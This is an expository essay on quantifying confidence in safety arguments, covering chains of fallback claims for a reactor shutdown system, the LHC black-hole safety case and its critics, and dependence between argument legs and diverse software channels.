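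Conditional confidence can fall along the chain while cumulative confidence rises. For example, conditional confidences of 90, 80 and 50 per cent give cumulative confidences of 90, 98 and 99 per cent. This pattern is quite plausible, because an assessor who imagines that both the proof and the simulated tests have misled her may have less faith in whatever the same engineers offer next. The third claim is still worth having. With the bounds of 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², it roughly halves the overall bound, from 0.02 to 0.01, even though it has only a 50 per cent chance of being true if the first two fail. In their 2024 talk, Bishop and colleagues recommended backup arguments "each claiming less but with more confidence", but only cumulative confidence has to rise along the chain.

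It is not clear whether cumulative or conditional confidence is easier for an expert to judge. In 2011 Bishop and colleagues considered asking an expert for a second point on the distribution of the pfd, a stronger claim than the first, which the expert would hold with very little confidence. They warned that experts are very poor at estimating the extreme tails of distributions. A cumulative confidence of 99.9 per cent is at the other end of the distribution but is just as extreme. For the conditional confidence, the expert only needs to choose a figure such as 90 per cent, but she has to judge the tests while supposing that the proof she has just approved is wrong, which may be harder than it sounds.

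### What a more certain primary claim is worth

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) mostly advise against putting numbers on the probabilities behind a piece of evidence, but they think "what if" experiments with a range of values can be very enlightening. For the shutdown system, one might ask what would happen if more work raised confidence in the primary claim from 90 to 99 per cent.

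How far the bound falls depends on what happens to the other confidences. If the other cumulative confidences stay at 99 and 99.9 per cent, the bound falls from 1.099 × 10⁻³ to 1.090 × 10⁻³, a drop of less than 1 per cent. If the conditional confidences of the fallback claims stay at 90 per cent instead, it falls to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, about a tenth of its original value.

To see why, imagine 10,000 different shutdown systems, each with a safety case like this one and the worst pfd in its range.

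| | pfd 10⁻⁷ | pfd 10⁻⁴ | pfd 10⁻² | pfd 1 | Expected failures if each system faces one demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra work | 9,000 | 900 | 90 | 10 | 11.0 |
| After, other cumulative confidences fixed | 9,900 | 0 | 90 | 10 | 10.9 |
| After, conditional confidences fixed | 9,900 | 90 | 9 | 1 | 1.1 |

In both cases, 900 systems move into the best group. In the second row, they all come from the group with a pfd of 10⁻⁴, which caused almost none of the failures, and the ten systems that fail on every demand remain. In the third row, nine tenths of every bad group move, including nine of the ten worst systems.

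The right row depends on the kind of work. Searching for rare timing faults, each of which could affect at most one demand in 20,000, might make the primary claim more likely to be true. But it would do nothing about a specification that omits a whole mode of operation, so the second row is about right. If an independent team rechecks the specification and is equally likely to find large and small omissions, the third row is closer. A check that was especially good at finding large omissions could lower the bound further. If the worst case it left was 100 systems with a pfd of 10⁻⁴, the bound would be about 10⁻⁶.

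So raising confidence in the primary claim from 90 to 99 per cent could improve the bound by a factor of a thousand or hardly at all. The engineers can't tell which from the new figure alone, and need to reassess every confidence in the chain after the extra work. Bishop and colleagues consider it hard to raise confidence in a main claim, though they ask whether there are some easy gains.

### Dividing a risk target among the claims

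Suppose the plant's safety case requires an expected pfd of no more than 10⁻³. The three-claim chain gives 1.1 × 10⁻³, slightly over the limit. The terms for the three doubts are about 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the last term makes up most of the total. The terms increase because the gap between bounds grows a hundredfold at each step while the doubt shrinks only tenfold.

To keep the terms from growing, the doubt would have to shrink as fast as the gap grows. If the bound after a claim is 100 times higher than the claim's own bound, its conditional doubt should be about one in a hundred. Engineers can either improve the evidence for the claim or add another claim between the two bounds.

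Since B is a sum, the engineers can also work backwards from the target. They give each term an allowance and divide it by the term's gap to find the largest doubt they can accept. For a target of 10⁻³, the first two terms total at most 10⁻⁴, even if the assessor has no confidence in the primary claim. The engineers might allow another 10⁻⁴ for the doubt about the claim of 10⁻⁴, which they can meet with 99 per cent confidence in that claim. That leaves 8 × 10⁻⁴ for the doubt about the claim of 10⁻², so they need about 99.92 per cent cumulative confidence in it, slightly more than the 99.9 per cent they already have.

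A target of 10⁻⁵ is much harder. One possible division gives 10⁻⁷ to the primary claim's own bound and the rest to the three doubts:

| If this claim is false | Allowance | Largest cumulative doubt | Conditional confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.030% | 99.0% |
| 10⁻² | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.00039% | 98.7% |

With an outer bound of 1, the doubt left at the end of the chain must be smaller than the target, as it must for a single claim. For a target of 10⁻⁵, the assessor still needs more than 99.999 per cent confidence that at least one claim in the chain is true.

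But with a single claim, the assessor needs that confidence in a pfd below 10⁻⁵. With the chain, she needs it only in a pfd below 10⁻², a bound a thousand times looser, and she can build it up from three pieces of evidence. This seems to be the main advantage of the design. The weak point is the 98.7 per cent in the last row, because she must be almost sure of the trials on the installed equipment even after supposing that the proof and tens of thousands of simulated demands were both misleading.

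### Where independence matters

The claims are all about one unknown number, the system's pfd, and the cumulative confidences give the probability that it is in each range. The chain formula therefore doesn't assume that the claims fail independently. Multiplying the conditional doubts doesn't assume independence either, because each conditional confidence is already conditional on the previous claim being false.

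An assessor can make this assumption without noticing when justifying the numbers. Suppose that 23,000 simulated demands without a failure, taken alone, give 90 per cent confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴. An assessor who uses this 90 per cent as the conditional confidence is assuming that the tests would be just as trustworthy if the proof were wrong. If the same mistake affects both, the right figure is lower. In the extreme case, the tests are always misleading when the proof is wrong, so the conditional confidence is zero and the fallback claim does not lower the bound. If that were true of both fallback claims, the bound would be back at 0.1.

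The engineers could avoid the assumption by running twice as many tests. About 46,000 demands without a failure would on their own support a claim of 10⁻⁴ with 99 per cent confidence, by the same calculation that gave 4,602 demands for 10⁻³. The assessor could use that 99 per cent as the cumulative confidence in the first fallback claim, however errors in the proof and the tests are related. She would still need the tests to represent real demands and to reveal every failure.

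Independence can also matter within the argument for each claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) compares two ways of calculating confidence in a claim from confidence in its parts. The first subtracts the sum of the doubts about the parts from 1. This gives a lower limit on the confidence however the parts are related, because the chance that at least one part is false can't exceed the sum of their separate chances of being false. The second multiplies the confidences in the parts, which is exact if the parts are independent.

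For ten assumptions with 99 per cent confidence each, subtracting the total doubt from 100 per cent gives 90 per cent confidence, and multiplying the confidences gives 90.4 per cent. For twenty assumptions with 95 per cent confidence each, the first method gives zero and the second gives about 36 per cent. In the paper's own exercises, confidence falls quickly with either method. For 95 per cent confidence in the main claim, every part must have at least 95 per cent, and most must have well over that.

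A chain limits the pfd if any one of its claims is true, so adding a claim can only lower the doubt. The argument for each claim, however, needs every part to be true, so each extra assumption lowers confidence in it. A good fallback claim therefore has a short argument with few assumptions. For example, the trials on the installed equipment support a claim of only 10⁻², but they don't depend on the specification, the proof tools or the simulator.

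## The safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider

Physicists have published a real safety argument with a structure similar to that of the imaginary shutdown system. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva in which CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, collides protons at very high energies. Before it started in 2008, some people feared that the collisions would create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN asked five physicists, the LHC Safety Assessment Group, to review the arguments. Their *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) found "no basis for any conceivable threat". Its case on black holes relies on detailed calculations in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008). Mangano was also a member of the group.

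The argument has several steps, and each later step is meant to hold even if the earlier ones are wrong. The physicists did not say how confident they were in any step.

### From no black holes to harmless ones

The first claim is that the LHC can't make black holes. A proton collision releases about as much energy as two colliding mosquitoes, and in Einstein's general relativity the gravity between fundamental particles is far too weak to form a black hole. This claim assumes that general relativity holds at very short distances. In some speculative theories, space has extra dimensions too small to notice, and gravity becomes much stronger at distances smaller than these dimensions. Giddings and Mangano report that most physicists in the field find this possibility fascinating but somewhat unlikely.

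The next step drops the assumption about gravity at short distances. If the LHC did make black holes, they should decay almost at once. Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes lose energy as radiation. No experiment had detected this radiation, so Ellis and colleagues also give a reason that doesn't depend on it. Quantum mechanics allows a black hole made from quarks and gluons, the particles inside protons, to turn back into them, because no conservation law forbids it. Giddings and Mangano expect this to take about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Both reasons assume that standard quantum mechanics applies to black holes.

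If that assumption is wrong too, the black holes might be stable, and the argument then relies on cosmic rays. These are particles from space, some with far more energy than the LHC can produce. Ellis and colleagues estimate that cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes' worth of collisions on the Earth without destroying it. But the comparison is imperfect, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move at nearly the speed of light and might pass straight through the Earth, whereas one made by two beams colliding head-on could be slow enough to stay.

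Most black holes would start with an electric charge because they would form from charged quarks. Matter slows charged objects in a well-understood way. Giddings and Mangano calculate that the Earth would stop such black holes up to a mass of about 7 TeV (trillion electron volts), half the LHC's design collision energy. The Sun would stop much heavier ones. The Earth and the Sun have survived for billions of years, so stable charged black holes must be harmless if they exist.

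Giddings and Mangano then drop the assumption that the black holes stay charged. They know of no consistent theory in which a black hole loses its charge but doesn't decay, since both processes depend on similar quantum effects. But a stable, neutral black hole would interact with matter only through gravity and could pass through the Sun as well as the Earth.

For these black holes, they first work out how fast one could grow if trapped in the Earth. The answer depends on the crossover distance, beyond which gravity behaves as it does in ordinary three-dimensional space. If this distance is less than about 20 nanometres, the growth would take longer than the natural lifetime of the solar system. If it is larger, the Earth might last only tens or hundreds of thousands of years.

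They rule out the larger distances with white dwarfs, the dense remains of burnt-out stars. White dwarfs would stop even neutral black holes made by cosmic rays, and the black holes would then consume the stars. In the most extreme case, no white dwarf of about the Sun's mass could survive more than a few thousand years. Astronomers have found white dwarfs more than a billion years old, which rules out crossover distances above about 1.5 nanometres.

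This step assumes that familiar physics governs how matter falls towards a black hole, that enough cosmic rays hit the white dwarfs, and that the stars stop the resulting black holes. It needs no theory of what happens inside a black hole. Where Giddings and Mangano were unsure, they assumed the worst case, such as the fastest growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars. They also checked neutron stars, which are denser than white dwarfs. The magnetic fields of neutron stars deflect many cosmic rays, so this check relies partly on black holes created in a companion star and partly on neutrinos, which magnetic fields don't deflect.

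The calculations apply only up to a certain collision energy, so *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) repeats the analysis for a proposed collider of 100 TeV, about seven times the LHC's design energy.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use the LHC to show why a tiny calculated risk may be misleading. Their paper appeared in the *Journal of Risk Research* in 2010. They write X for a catastrophe and A for the argument being sound:

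P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A safety report can estimate only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. Suppose that estimate is one in a billion, the chance that the argument is seriously flawed is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

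The formula resembles the two-term bound, but it splits the risk according to whether the argument is sound, while the two-term bound splits it according to whether the claim is true. Because an unsound argument can have a true conclusion, the chance that the argument is flawed is usually higher than the chance that the claim is false, and P(X | not A) may be well below 1.

Ord and colleagues divide flaws into three kinds:

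- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years from its heat. He didn't know about radioactivity, which supplies additional heat.
- **Model.** The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant physics but left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15.
- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

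An argument is sound only if its theory and model are adequate and its calculations are correct. To estimate how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues collected error rates from several fields.

| What researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers that journals retracted | 0.006% |
| The same, adjusted to the scrutiny that top journals receive | 0.1–1% |
| Hospital drug administrations with a dose error | 1–2% |
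| Flawed statistical results in samples from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | about 11% |
| Errors in audits of working spreadsheets | about 88% |

Ord and colleagues conclude that a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake in each simple calculation is not unreasonable, and that many arguments have at least that chance of a serious flaw. Their evidence for physics is indirect, since most of the figures they cite come from medicine and office work, and they accept that researchers in the hard sciences may make fewer errors. The figures also include many slips that would not change a paper's conclusion, although retraction counts probably miss many serious flaws.

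The most relevant example is an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State. People worried that it would create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the physicists' upper limit on the risk.

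In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a significant flaw in the argument that experts had missed. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe a destroyed Earth. They corrected for this and put the risk below 10⁻¹² a year, so the conclusion still held. The example supports a fairly high P(not A), but it also gives some reason to think that P(X | not A) is low.

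Ord and colleagues calculate that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, with 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the probability that the safety argument is flawed multiplied by the probability of catastrophe given a flaw must be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one argument of this quality in 10,000 had a serious flaw, the probability of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They think it overly bold to assume this without a substantial argument. They conclude that the 2008 report should not settle the question and that people from outside theoretical physics should help to estimate the missing probabilities.

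They nevertheless praise Giddings and Mangano for using several arguments, each addressing part of the doubt left by the one before. This makes the 0.15 per cent look less bold than they suggest. For instance, an error in the white dwarf calculation would matter only if the LHC also made black holes that neither decayed nor kept their charge.

### The physicists and their critics

Ord presented the argument at an Oxford conference in July 2008, with Mangano in the audience. According to *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, Reason magazine's report on the meeting, Mangano objected: "I can apply that estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance to everything." Ord replied that his analysis applied only to experiments that threaten human survival. In the paper, he and his colleagues consider dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of a way for this to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely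 to do so, and the two risks cancel out.

Mangano's objection is fair if it is aimed only at the error rate, which is much the same for harmless and dangerous experiments. Any difference in risk between them must come from P(X | not A), which Ord and colleagues admit is the number they know least about. In a correction to the article, Ord estimated the overall probability of disaster at between one in 10,000 and one in a million. Even one in a million amounts to 6,500 expected deaths.

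In *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008), the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga questions the physics behind the safety argument. He describes black holes that decay slowly when small and so have time to grow inside the Earth. In his example, a black hole of about one kilogram would radiate roughly 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, more than 1,000 times the heat flowing out of the Earth. This radiation would limit the black hole's growth, so a white dwarf containing one could survive for billions of years. Plaga also doubts that white dwarfs would stop the lightest black holes, whose behaviour physicists can't yet predict reliably.

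In *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) replied that Plaga had applied the mass-radius relation for ordinary black holes at a size where it doesn't hold. They put the power at about 0.1 microwatts, 10²³ times lower than his figure. They also said their white dwarf limits would still hold in his scenario. In a later version of his paper, Plaga answered that they had calculated the power with the standard theory of Hawking radiation, which his scenario replaces, and had ignored his point about the lightest black holes. He also objected to a 2009 argument against catastrophic growth by the physicists behind the model he used, because their result depends on an upper limit on one parameter that he says they don't justify.

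In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, the legal scholar Johnson (2017) focuses more on how the argument developed. In 1999 physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might. A CERN group relied on Hawking radiation in its 2003 safety argument, a leading physicist questioned the theory in 2004, and the white dwarf argument followed in 2008. Johnson thinks this pattern could be a sign that the research was aimed at a particular result. He quotes Ellis calling the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion", though Ellis meant that every new worry comes back to the cosmic-ray argument.

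Johnson himself says none of this makes the LHC dangerous. Coming late does not weaken the white dwarf evidence. But the 1999 assurance lasted only two years, which is a reason to be careful about very high confidence in any single step.

### How far the steps fit a numerical chain

Each fallback claim in the shutdown system's chain allows a higher probability of failure, but most of the LHC steps allow no harm. If the collider can't make black holes, or if they decay at once, the risk from them is zero. If the bound at every step is zero, the chain formula reduces to its last term, which multiplies the doubt left after all the steps by the outer bound. The steps therefore work more like argument legs for a single claim of no harm, except that each step drops an assumption made by the one before.

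The claim about slow growth is the closest to a true fallback claim. It allows for the possibility that a stable black hole is inside the Earth, but limits what the black hole could do. With four or more extra dimensions and no unusual distortion of space, the black hole would weigh only about 100,000 tonnes after some 100 billion years. However, this is a weaker claim about the amount and timing of harm, not a higher bound on its probability.

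The slow-growth and white dwarf arguments also only partly back each other up. Slow growth covers crossover distances below 20 nanometres and white dwarfs cover those above 1.5 nanometres, so the arguments overlap only from 1.5 to 20 nanometres. If the white dwarf calculation were wrong, slow growth would give no protection above 20 nanometres.

Plaga's objection points to another difference. A numerical chain covers every possibility, because a pfd that exceeds one bound must fall in one of the higher ranges. An argument in words can miss some possibilities even when its claims seem to cover them all. For example, black holes that decay slowly fit neither "the black holes decay at once" nor "the black holes are stable."

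For illustration, an assessor might be 90 per cent confident that the LHC can't make black holes, and 99.9 per cent confident that any it did make would decay at once. The chance that both claims are wrong would then be one in 10,000. With an outer bound of 1, she could meet the limit of 1,000 expected deaths only if she were about 99.85 per cent confident in the remaining steps. She would have to be that confident even supposing that space has extra dimensions and that physicists are wrong about how black holes decay. In that case, the age of white dwarfs would be just as well established, but she would have less reason to trust a calculation of how black holes behave inside them.

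## When claims fail together

If an assessor supposes that one claim in a chain is false, they may also have to trust the next one less. The later steps of the LHC argument had this problem. The shutdown system has it too, because the engineers who produced the proof and the tests relied on much of the same information.

### Mistakes that claims share

Suppose nobody has thought of a leak that leaves the shutdown system's temperature sensors dry, so they read low while the core overheats. The proof shows only that the code follows its specification, the simulated demands don't include such a leak, and technicians heat the sensors directly in the trials on the installed equipment. If these leaks cause more than one in a hundred of the plant's real demands, the pfd is above 10⁻² and all three claims in the chain are false.

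A wrong specification can undermine both the proof and the simulated tests if the testers worked from it, and so can a shared data set. Engineers might use temperature records from an older plant both to set the response time in the specification and to generate the simulated demands. If the coolant heats up faster in the new plant, both claims rest on the wrong figures. If the same people assess every claim, one wrong belief about the plant can make them too confident in all of them.

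In the earlier chain with only two claims, the primary claim is 10⁻⁷ with 90 per cent confidence and the fallback is 10⁻⁴. With 90 per cent conditional confidence in the fallback claim, the chance of failure at the next demand is at most about 0.01. With only 30 per cent, the doubt left after both claims is 0.1 × 0.7, and the bound rises to about 0.07. The primary claim alone gives a bound of 0.1, so the fallback claim now lowers it very little.

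Conditional confidence can easily fall this far. Suppose we can be 90 per cent confident in the tests if the proof failed for a separate reason, such as a bug in the proof tool, but can have no confidence in them if it failed because of a mistake that also affects the tests. If shared mistakes account for two thirds of the doubt about the primary claim, the conditional confidence is 0.9 × 1/3, or 30 per cent.

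| Share of the doubt that comes from shared mistakes | Conditional confidence in the fallback claim | Bound on failure at the next demand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.010 |
| One tenth | 81% | 0.019 |
| One third | 60% | 0.040 |
| Two thirds | 30% | 0.070 |
| All | 0% | 0.100 |

Even if only a tenth of the doubt comes from shared mistakes, the bound nearly doubles. More testing of the same kind hardly helps. If two thirds of the doubt comes from shared mistakes, otherwise conclusive tests would lower the bound only from 0.070 to 0.067. The engineers would do better to look for the shared mistakes, for example by asking people who have never seen the specification to choose the test conditions.

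### A weaker bound or another argument

Most research on shared mistakes concerns argument legs rather than fallback claims. For the shutdown system, an extra leg would be another argument that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁷, while the fallback claim is that it is at most 10⁻⁴.

For the first demand, a leg and a fallback claim are worth about the same. A leg with a 90 per cent chance of being right when the proof is wrong would raise confidence in 10⁻⁷ to 99 per cent, making the two-term bound about 0.01, as it is with the fallback claim. But the leg could require far more testing, because 90 per cent confidence takes about 23 million tests for 10⁻⁷, compared with about 23,000 for 10⁻⁴. The leg, like the primary claim, is worth more over a long period of operation.

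In both cases, the benefit depends on how likely two arguments are to be wrong together. Much of what researchers have learned about legs therefore also applies to chains.

### The comparison with diverse software

In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) compared argument legs with diverse software, in which separate teams write programs for the same job in the hope that one will work when another fails. In experiments, such programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Eckhardt and Lee suggested in 1985 that this happens because some inputs are harder to handle than others, and a hard input is more likely to make both programs fail.

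Suppose one demand in 100 is hard, and each of two programs has a 10 per cent chance of mishandling a hard demand and never mishandles an easy one. Each program then fails on one demand in 1,000 (a pfd of 10⁻³). If their failures were independent, both would fail on one demand in a million. Instead, both fail on one in 100 of the hard demands, which is one in 10,000 of all demands.

Bloomfield and Littlewood expect arguments to behave similarly. If engineers discover that their tests didn't represent real use, they have reason to think they "do not understand things well" in general. That gives them reason to doubt the specification behind the proof too. Using many different people may not solve this. Henrion and Fischhoff found that for more than a century, physicists around the world were overconfident about measurements of constants such as the speed of light.

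In Bloomfield and Littlewood's model, a leg may have false assumptions, and some doubt remains even if its assumptions are true. In one example, each leg has a 10 per cent chance of false assumptions and leaves 10 per cent doubt otherwise. They cautiously treat the claim as false if the assumptions are false, so a single leg gives 81 per cent confidence. The benefit of adding a similar leg depends on the chance that both sets of assumptions are false:

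| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence with two legs |
|---|---|
| 10% | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% | 89.1% |

The figures stay below 90 per cent because, in the model, two sound legs support the claim no better than one. If two sound legs made the claim certain, independent legs would give 97.2 per cent. These figures are illustrations, and the paper has no data on the most important number, the chance that both sets of assumptions are false.

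Combining a testing leg with a proof leg gives higher confidence, because a sound proof leaves no doubt about the claim. If each leg has a 10 per cent chance of resting on false assumptions, and these chances are independent, confidence in the claim is 98.1 per cent. If the chance that both sets of assumptions are false were 5 per cent instead of 1 per cent, confidence would fall to 94.5 per cent and the doubt would be almost three times as large.

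The evidence can also link the legs, because a single failure in testing refutes the claim that the software has no faults, however good the proof looked. But 6,635 successful demands and one failure would still support a pfd below 10⁻³ with 99 per cent confidence, which can serve as the fallback claim.

Engineers could also deliberately choose legs with different weaknesses. Bloomfield and Littlewood offer the optimistic view that this could be easier with arguments than with programs, because engineers may know more about where an argument is weak. The drawback is that engineers can assume less in each leg, so each leg probably needs more evidence.

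### A model of verification and testing

Littlewood and Wright (2007) studied the combination of proof and testing in more detail in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*. The claim is that a system's probability of failure on demand is at most 10⁻³. One leg of the argument is a formal verification that the system meets its specification, and the other is a series of tests without a failure. Testers need an oracle to decide whether the system responded correctly to each test, and the oracle can be wrong.

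They used a Bayesian belief network, a diagram in which arrows connect uncertain quantities that affect one another, with a table of probabilities for each quantity. A wrong specification makes a high pfd more likely and can make a wrong oracle more likely too. Twelve numbers describe an expert's beliefs:

- Three give the chances that the specification and the oracle are both right, both wrong, or right in only one case or the other.
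- Two give the chance that the system is perfect, with a right and with a wrong specification.
- Four describe the likely size of the pfd if the system is not perfect.
- Two give the chances that verification rejects a perfect system or passes an imperfect one.
- One is the number of tests.

Littlewood and Wright cautiously assumed that a system always passes verification if the specification is wrong, and always passes tests if the oracle is wrong. The next table shows the doubt about the claim after the system passes 4,602 tests, verification, or both. In each row, a wrong specification and a wrong oracle tend to occur together.

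| Initial chance that the specification is right, and the same for the oracle | Doubt after verification only | Doubt after testing only | Doubt after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.12 | 0.074 | 0.062 |
| 60% | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 40% | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Adding verification to testing reduces the doubt by about a sixth in the top row and about a twentieth in the bottom row. An assessor who multiplied the two separate doubts in the top row would get about 0.009, which is far too low.

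In a more encouraging example from Littlewood and Wright, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, and both together leave 0.045. They describe the link between the two errors as slightly stronger here than in the table, but they list a 10 per cent chance that the specification and the oracle are both wrong, which is lower than the 17.5 per cent expected if the errors were independent. With their formula and otherwise the same beliefs, the doubt after both legs would be about 0.07 if the errors were independent and about 0.09 if the link were as strong as they say. The large reduction in doubt therefore depends on assuming that the errors tend not to coincide, which would be hard to justify in practice.

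### Good results that lower confidence

In the model, favourable evidence can also make an expert less confident. In one example, the expert starts with 80.01 per cent confidence in the claim. Success in 10,006 tests raises this to 99.96 per cent. If the system then passes verification, confidence falls to 96.71 per cent, although verification alone would have raised the initial confidence to 96.59 per cent.

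The expert in this case is almost sure that the specification is right, but also thinks that the system almost certainly has a fault and that verification against a right specification would find it. After the tests, the system has only about a 1 per cent chance of passing verification if the specification is right, but is certain to pass if the specification is wrong. When it passes, the expert's doubt about the specification therefore rises from about 0.04 per cent to 3.7 per cent. A wrong specification would probably mean a high pfd and also a wrong oracle, which would have made the tests worthless.

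Testing can lower confidence even without a verification leg. In one case, 17,921 tests without a failure reduce it from 99.6 to 66.8 per cent, because the expert starts to suspect that the oracle is missing failures. In another, 19,921 tests would raise confidence from 59.1 to 70.8 per cent on their own, but they add less than a hundredth of a percentage point after a successful verification.

Littlewood and Wright found these cases by numerical search. They acknowledge that some of the beliefs look unrealistic, and they leave open whether real experts would ever hold them. Changing the claim to say that the system never fails also avoids some of the problem. Tests without a failure can't lower confidence in that claim, because a perfect system always passes.

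It is reasonable to be suspicious of an oracle that never reports a failure, so an assessor should judge each cumulative confidence in a chain from all the evidence together. If the proof team and the test team each report a confidence based on their own work, the combined evidence may support less than the higher of the two.

### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid part of the dependence by combining two different kinds of claim. They consider a reactor with two channels, either of which can shut it down. Channel A is complex and almost certainly has faults, so its engineers estimate its probability of failure on demand (pfd). Channel B is simple enough that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail dangerously, so its engineers estimate the probability that it is not perfect.

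Both channels can fail together only if A fails and B is imperfect. An imperfect B might still work when A fails, but Littlewood and Rushby assume that it doesn't. If pA is A's pfd and pB is the probability that B is imperfect, then:

P(both channels fail at the next demand) ≤ pA × pB

With a pA of 10⁻³ and a pB of 10⁻², the bound is 10⁻⁵.

Multiplying pA, the probability that channel A fails on a given demand, by pB, the probability that channel B is imperfect, requires these two events to be independent once pA and pB are known. This is easier to defend than independence between two failures. If both channels are faulty, a failure of A suggests that the demand is hard, which makes B more likely to fail as well. But whether B is perfect does not change from one demand to the next, so a hard demand gives no information about whether B has a fault.

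In practice, the assessor doesn't know pA and pB, and her beliefs about them may be linked. If A fails in testing because its designers misunderstood the requirements, she should worry that B's designers did too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C that the channels share a mistake, and assume that both channels are then certain to fail. The bound becomes:

C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

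Here PA and PB are her estimates assuming no shared mistake. In their example, C is 10⁻⁵, PA is 10⁻³ and PB is 10⁻², so the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Reducing PA and PB to 10⁻⁴ each would lower their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be just over 10⁻⁵.

A C of 10⁻⁵ requires 99.999 per cent confidence that the channels share no mistake. Bloomfield and colleagues doubted that real experts would ever express such confidence in a claim. Littlewood and Rushby think that level of confidence is plausible here because the two channels have little in common except a few critical safety requirements, which engineers examine very closely. But a missed hazard could still make both channels fail. If C were 0.01, the bound would be about 0.01 however good the channels were.

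This formula is a chain whose first bound is zero. The primary claim is that B is perfect, so the pair never fails. If B is imperfect, the fallback claim is that the pair fails no more often than A. If the channels share a mistake, neither claim holds and the outer bound is 1. Putting these bounds and doubts into the chain formula gives the same expression.

A larger C could also be acceptable if the plant's engineers could show that the channels would work at least 99 times in 100 despite a shared mistake. A C of 10⁻³ would then add only 10⁻⁵ to the bound.

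The idea also works for a single system. Littlewood and Rushby observe that the failure probability of highly assured software is at most the probability that it is imperfect multiplied by its pfd if it is imperfect. This calculation does not require assuming independence, but the assessor has to estimate the pfd while supposing that the proof missed a fault. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later considered a "quasi-perfect" channel in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. This corresponds to a chain whose first bound is tiny instead of zero.

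### When the dependence is unknown

If the assessor cannot estimate C, she can use the method in Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (2013), which needs only her confidence in a bound for each channel. In their example, she is 95 per cent confident that A's pfd is below 10⁻⁵ and 95 per cent confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻². The method multiplies the bounds and adds the doubts, so she can be at least 90 per cent confident that the pair's pfd is below 10⁻⁷, no matter how the two doubts are related.

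In the worst case allowed by the same beliefs, her doubts coincide, so there is a 5 per cent chance that neither channel is any use. The expected pfd is then about 0.05, 500,000 times higher than 10⁻⁷. A safety case that quoted only the 10⁻⁷ and the 90 per cent would give a reader little idea of this. If she could also be certain that A's pfd is below 10⁻³ and B's probability of imperfection below 0.1, the expected pfd would be at most 10⁻⁵.

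For two channels that both have faults, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, put a number on the doubt about independence itself. They had heard engineers argue that cautious figures for each channel would make up for any dependence between them. In the paper's example, each channel has a pfd of 10⁻³, and the assessor is 90 per cent confident that they fail together no more often than independent channels would. The pair can't be worse than a single channel, so its expected pfd is at most:

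0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.1 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁴

This has the same form as the two-term bound, with an outer bound of 10⁻³. The 10 per cent doubt about independence makes the result about 100 times worse than multiplication alone would give, but still ten times better than one channel alone.

### Soundness before numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby require an argument to be sound before anyone puts a probability on it. This rule is part of Assurance 2.0, their method for building and reviewing safety cases, and they explain it in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025). Reviewers first check that the argument is logically valid and that the evidence justifies its claims. They then look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. The engineers must answer every defeater or show that the risk it leaves is negligible. The reviewers assign probabilities to the remaining doubt only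 after these steps.

The aim is an indefeasible argument, meaning that no credible new information would change the reviewers' judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, engineers were seriously concerned about how seals would perform in the cold. Managers relied instead on numerical risk estimates that took too little account of uncertainty.

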